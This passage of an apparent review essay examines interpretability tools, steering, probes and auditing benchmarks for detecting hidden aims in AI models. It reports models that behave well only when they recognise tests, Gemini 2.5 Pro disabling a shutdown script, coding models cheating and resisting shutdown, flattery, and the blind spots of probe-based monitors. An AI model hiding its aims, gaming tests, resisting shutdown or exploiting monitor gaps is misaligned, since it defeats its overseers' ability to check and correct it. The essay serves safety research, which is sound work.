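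Measuring internals plays a supporting role here. Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by the limited amount of such work it has done on recent models. It gives more weight to the steering experiments that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, which bear directly on whether the model is deliberately hiding something. But it says it has no direct evidence that such steering would reliably expose a model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests. It also didn't use the steering in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers.

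I think this is about the right weight for the current evidence. In its summary of the six risks, Anthropic rates the model's likely lack of harmful tendencies as a moderate reason for reassurance about five of them, and a weak reason for the other, which is that the model might set up a copy of itself outside Anthropic's monitoring.

The balance may have to change as models improve. A developer can argue that a model is too bad at keeping secrets to have hidden an aim only while models are bad at it, and the rise from 0% to 3.8% suggests that this may not last long. Evidence from real use, the report's other main support, would then become less reliable too, because a model good at hiding an aim could also wait until nobody was checking. Evidence from internals would be most valuable at that point, since it doesn't depend on the model revealing its aim in words.

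For the steering experiments to support a claim of safety, researchers would need to know their sensitivity. They could train a set of models that misbehave only when they classify a situation as real, then have auditors who don't know which models these are try to expose them by suppressing their recognition of tests. If the auditors exposed 15 out of 20, the sensitivity would probably be between 51% and 91%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean result would then lower an initial estimate of a 10% chance of this kind of hidden aim to between about 1% and 5%. A safety case could state such a figure and let others dispute the 10%, the choice of the 20 models and whether the new model resembles them.

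## What can a research programme that puts measurement first deliver?

A research programme that puts measurement first builds instruments and finds out how often they are wrong before it uses them to develop corrections, or at least at the same time. A lot of its work is therefore on the instruments, and this work, such as finding out how often steering exposes a hidden aim, would not make any model safer by itself. The opposite approach starts with corrections, in which developers change the training, see whether the model behaves better and keep whatever helps.

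If developers start with corrections, their results can be only as good as the score they use to choose between them. AI agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study can propose hundreds of corrections, but if a benchmark rewards the wrong thing, more attempts make it more likely that one will exploit the flaw. As corrections become easier to generate, trustworthy measurements become scarcer by comparison. This is the best argument for working on measurement first, though it applies to behavioural measurements as much as to internal ones.

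Researchers disagree about what counts as progress in measurement. Some would judge a new tool for reading activations by how much of the network it explains, others by whether it beats a simple prompt at a useful task. Others would ask whether it helps auditors find more faults in a model, or whether its readings lead to falsifiable predictions.

### Explaining the whole network

The oldest version of the programme aims to reverse-engineer a model completely. Its supporters argue that only a full account can rule out a hidden fault. They measure progress by how much of a behaviour an explanation covers and whether it still holds when they intervene on the model. One such test is causal scrubbing. Suppose researchers think a component responds only to whether a sentence mentions a doctor. They can replace its activation with one from any other sentence that mentions a doctor, and the model's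 output should stay the same. If the output changes, their explanation is incomplete.

Current methods would fail a strict version of this test. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Leo Gao, a supporter of the programme, therefore recommends starting with looser tests and tightening them as methods improve.

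Better coverage doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right, even for a tiny network. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. In 2023, one team published an explanation of the algorithm these networks learn. In 2024, a second team argued that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them.

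This research also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 9 billion weights, training one kind of replacement network that makes circuits easier to trace can take thousands of hours of processor time. Barez and colleagues compare six research programmes and rate this one as slow to have an impact and hard to scale, but the most robust to deception. The robustness rating describes what complete understanding would achieve, since nobody yet has a complete account of a large model to test.

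### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future systems and chooses a proxy task. This is an objective test on current models that should show whether the team is nearing a solution. If the problem is that models behave well only because they recognise tests, a proxy task might be to stop a current model from recognising a set of tests and see whether its behaviour changes. The team tries simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its reasoning, and tries elaborate ones only if these fail. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but the team advises them to stop after a fixed time, often two weeks, and look for a task that their findings help with.

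This advice comes partly from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. The team had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more by testing SAEs on a task. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle new kinds of data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs were still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. The team cut back its SAE research, and doubts that it could have made that decision confidently using reconstruction scores.

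The team's preference for simple methods was useful in investigating a case of apparent resistance to being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it was told that asking for the next problem would lead to its being switched off before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be switched off. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they didn't need to examine its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every such case.

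Critics often say that pragmatic work yields neither understanding nor the best results. The shutdown case lends this some support, since the result came entirely from a better prompt, and Barez and colleagues note that prompting often controls behaviour better than methods that intervene on internals. Even the team's favourite success with internals, the steering that suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed the model's behaviour without explaining it.

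Nanda's team accepts much of this. It doesn't insist on using internals, and it compares them with prompting to find out when they are worth the trouble. This answers the complaint about results well, because a team that adopts whatever works best has no reason to keep a method that does worse than prompting. The complaint about understanding still stands. And because the team may use other methods, a success for its pragmatic programme isn't necessarily a success for measuring internals.

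The Sonnet 4.5 example doesn't quite fit the team's recipe either. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did the steering, and it starts by exploring a puzzling behaviour with every tool it has, using objective tasks mainly as a final check. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group is unusually successful but doesn't expect many others to do as well without firmer limits.

Richard Ngo goes further and argues, as in his earlier comparison with Galileo, that choosing projects by their expected uses steers researchers away from the most important discoveries. Other researchers replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda's team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some people should do it, but thinks too many people already do it because they enjoy it.

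Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that responds only to open admissions such as "I should lie now" will score well on a test set full of admissions but fail to detect strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways in which a method could do well on the task without meeting the goal. This is especially hard for deception because researchers have few reliably labelled examples to compare the task with.

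### Auditing as a science of scores

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Samuel Marks (2025) proposes that everyone who works on audits build tools to raise a single score, the success rate of AI auditing agents on a standard set of test models. People who design network architectures agree that they want better prediction of text for a given amount of computing, but alignment researchers have no similar shared goal. As a result, he argues, they can't tell which methods are working, newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few influential people set the direction.

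The agents are essential to this plan because researchers can run fresh copies as often as they like, with and without a tool. Researchers can therefore test very different tools in the same way. For example, under this proposal, a tool that compares a model before and after training counts as progress if it helps agents discover that training on insecure code has made the model misbehave in general.

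Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, attached large caveats. In August 2025, he knew of only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, the one with a hidden objective that four human teams had also examined. He estimated that building it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, although he thought another would take 1.5 to 3 months. The model was odd in ways unrelated to its fault, and its training data included documents that more or less stated the fault, so an auditor who found one of these documents had nearly finished. Anthropic's researchers also had to develop and test their agents on this same model, which tends to inflate results. AuditBench has since supplied 56 more models, but nobody knows how closely their planted faults resemble real ones.

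Ngo objects to the whole idea, calling a science of rising scores an oxymoron because great science produces new concepts that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. Machine learning researchers already improve scores without explaining what they have built, and he sees this as the reason alignment is such a problem. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, not to improve a score that somebody else chose. Their uncertainty about what to work on seems healthy to him, because the subject is confusing. He thinks a bad score would be worse than none because it would mislead them.

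Marks agreed about bad scores, but argued that people with a real insight can prove it by solving a problem that nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 with a bomb far more powerful for its weight than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He asked Ngo for reasons to think this particular score was bad.

Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that current models are unreliable at hiding an aim, so testers can learn a great deal by provoking them. He doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. If he is right, the tools that score highest today might be the wrong ones. Fabien Roger expects a method to expose a given fault either almost always or almost never, so he cares much less about a tool that raises success from 50% to 60% than about one that obviously helps a lot.

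Suppose agents find each of nine planted faults half the time and never find a tenth, for an average of 45%. One tool raises success on the nine to 60%, which brings the average to 54%. Another doesn't help with the nine but lets agents find the tenth every time, which brings the average to 55%. The two scores are almost equal, but only the second tool lets agents find a fault they could not find before.

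Roger's prediction fits AuditBench fairly well. Tools that used internals changed the average by only a few points, but an activation oracle raised success on one model from 1 audit in 16 to 14 in 16. Researchers who want a useful score should therefore report results for each fault separately and give most weight to faults that simple questioning doesn't expose. Ngo would still be right that if understanding deception requires a concept nobody has yet, no list of today's faults will contain it. This gives some researchers a reason to ignore the score, but it doesn't justify the whole field doing without one.

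### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Two models can get the same benchmark score even if one reasons soundly and the other has learned a shortcut. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explaining a model's internals could reveal the difference and so become part of evaluation. The explanations would have to be falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible and able to predict something new.

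Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". This is a valid translation, so the output alone doesn't show whether the model assumes that doctors are men. Now suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors or to men, and researchers can't tell which by testing the model on sentences like those in the training data.

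A sentence that nobody had tried, about a doctor who is plainly a woman, can test whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, it will be active and push the model towards the wrong gender. If it responds to men, it will stay inactive. Lee and colleagues hope that researchers could eventually use such predictions to discover a bias before anyone has thought of testing for it.

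Behavioural results can also lead researchers to suspect a flaw that a model may not have. In one standard task, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers found that a model could often get the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, which suggested that high scores came from a shortcut. But Lee and colleagues cite a later study in which models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily rely on that shortcut. The dataset made the shortcut possible, but the scores alone couldn't establish whether the models used it.

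The table shows how Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods. A concept bottleneck model must make its predictions using concepts that experts chose in advance. Attention methods show which parts of the input the model drew on.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
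| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements of the literature. The "yes" for probes looks generous, given how differently eight lie-detecting probes performed on the same answers when von Klinski and colleagues compared them.

Of the three standards, prediction is the most useful to a developer, and researchers can score it without knowing what a model believes. In CHIVE, which came close to testing this standard, the tools for reading internals did not improve on the transcript.

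### What measurement has delivered

The clearest practical result is a monitor that needs little extra computation, because a probe reads activations the model has already computed. A model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers adds 4,096, or about one for every two million the model does. Having a second model of the same size read the text would roughly double the computation.

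Several companies take advantage of this. Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic has built a defence against jailbreaks in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. OpenAI uses classifiers that read activations at every token to select what its automated investigators examine. However, a good AUROC in the laboratory was not enough to make probes work on real traffic. Google DeepMind's researchers found that existing probes performed badly when inputs changed from short texts to very long ones, and had to redesign them.

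Suppose a company can afford to have a large monitor read only 1% of conversations, and the monitor recognises 90% of the harmful conversations it reads. If the company chooses the conversations at random, the monitor will catch 0.9% of the harmful ones. If a probe chooses them instead, and the 1% it flags includes 90% of the harmful conversations, the monitor will catch 81%. A probe can therefore be very valuable without being more accurate than a model that reads the text, but the monitor never reads the 10% of harmful conversations that the probe misses.

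Misuse is also much easier to detect than deception. A person can usually tell from the text whether somebody is asking for help with a cyberattack, so researchers have good labels for fitting the probe and checking it later. The success of these monitors is therefore only weak evidence that a lie detector would work as well in production.

Auditors have also used internal measurements to get ideas about what to look for. When Anthropic's researchers first compared tools for auditing agents, the most helpful seemed to be tools that read internals and a tool that searched the training data. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment. The evidence came from a single test model, whose training data contained revealing documents. On AuditBench's larger collection, the best behavioural tools did better than those that read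 internals.

Even unreliable suggestions can be worth having, because checking a suggestion is often much easier than thinking of it. Marks notes that once an auditor suspects a model of sabotaging its successor's training, confirming this is relatively easy. If one suggestion in 20 were right and each cost two dollars to check, about what a CHIVE investigation cost, a developer would pay 40 dollars for each fault found, which is very cheap for a fault that nobody had suspected. This estimate assumes that the check works, so it doesn't apply to faults that a model can conceal from behavioural tests.

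The third result is a partial fix for those tests. The usual way to stop a model from recognising a test is to make the test more realistic, but Nanda's team points out that Sonnet 4.5 could detect text written by a language model, which ruled out most cheap ways of producing tests. Steering offered a way round this, and the team couldn't think of a method it expected to work better. A simple steering direction was enough, and SAEs did no better, although the field had hoped they would find cleaner directions for abstract concepts. Nobody has yet established how often such steering exposes a model that behaves well only because it recognises tests.

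### The missing standards

A developer can't tell from any of these results how well a new instrument compares with existing ones. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems. Researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error, circuits by how well they reproduce a behaviour, and steering by how much it changes a behaviour, although people use all three to steer models. Papers often report the examples where a method works and leave out the failures. Many don't compare the method with random directions or with a behavioural alternative.

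The survey proposes to judge every method on five things:

- whether the importance it assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on that component
- how much of the behaviour it accounts for
- whether the result survives a change of random seed, settings or wording
- whether the component is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether the explanation helps people predict or correct what the model does

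Most of these have formulas. For instance, the specificity of an intervention is

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and the comparison behaviours

If steering lowers sycophancy by 30 percentage points and shifts accuracy and refusals by 10 points each, its specificity is 30/50, or 0.6. Adding a third comparison behaviour leaves the specificity at 0.6 if that behaviour doesn't change, but lowers it to 0.4 if it changes by 25 points. So two laboratories can report different specificities for the same intervention unless they use the same comparison behaviours. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics isn't the only reasonable one, that thresholds for success would be somewhat arbitrary, and that a full evaluation might cost too much for large models.

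The framework also has no metric for a detector's sensitivity or false-positive rate, although the survey lists the share of real faults found as a priority for audits. This gap matters for alignment because a deception probe could have stable, specific and causally important directions and still miss most of the lies a developer cares about.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) offers a more limited standard, for claims about circuits that a company might submit to a regulator. The company first lists every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend. It then runs all the combinations and calculates

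π* = (number of analyses that support the most common claim) / (number of analyses)

The claim passes at tolerance α if π* is at least 1 − α. With three ways of ablating components, four thresholds and five random seeds, there are 60 analyses. If 45 of them support the same claim, π* is 0.75, and the claim fails at a tolerance of 10%. The regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis was right. Agreement doesn't make a claim true, since all 60 analyses could share an error, but a claim that changes with the threshold is a poor basis for a decision. The evidence for the proposal so far comes from one task in one model, and the planned replication on a second model had not yet been run.

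Standards for how papers word their claims would also help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which presents Joshi and colleagues' ratings of published claims, recommends that a paper state which level of causal claim it supports, which rival explanations remain and where the result applies. Automated checks of claims aren't yet dependable. On the same 186 claims, one language model marked 34% as going beyond their evidence and another marked 51%.

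Without agreed standards, it is also hard to tell whether the research as a whole is making models safer. Many researchers have assumed that understanding a model's mechanisms leads to safer systems, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested".

### The 2027 target

Anthropic has set a goal by which people can judge at least part of the programme. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He didn't define what counts as a problem or a detection, or say how much interpretability would have to contribute, and whether Anthropic meets the goal depends on all three.

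A fair test would need a list of problems that nobody chose to suit the instruments. Marks suggests using models already in public use, where users have discovered faults that nobody planted. Examples include Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on coding tasks and the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Auditors who didn't know about these faults could examine the models, and researchers could count how many of the faults the auditors found. The auditors could not be AI agents whose training data included news reports about the faults. The list would still omit any problem that users never noticed.

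"Most" means more than half. Auditors who find only half of such problems in the long run would still have a 5.8% chance of finding at least 14 out of 20, so auditors would need to find at least 15 of 20 to show at the usual 95% confidence level that they can detect most of them. "Reliably" should also mean with few false alarms. AuditBench counted an audit as successful if any of ten guesses was right, which could leave a developer with nine wrong guesses to investigate. To show that interpretability made the difference, auditors with access to internals should find problems that equally skilled auditors without it miss.

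The published results meet the target only if read generously. Anthropic's audits found seven of eight planted faults, but those audits were largely behavioural. In AuditBench, an agent with tools that used internals averaged only 46.9% success, even under the training conditions that best suited those tools. Results for individual faults vary even more. Apollo's probe caught most lies told in role-play, but other detectors missed nearly all spontaneous lies.

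Internal instruments can already detect most cases of some problems, mainly those for which researchers have good labels. No published test shows that they can detect most problems in a model whose faults nobody knows in advance. Anthropic may have better results that it hasn't released. To show that it had met the target, it could commit to a fixed list of the problems its auditors have found before it releases a model. It could then publish how many of the problems users later reported were on the list, and how many of those the auditors had found only by examining the model's internals.
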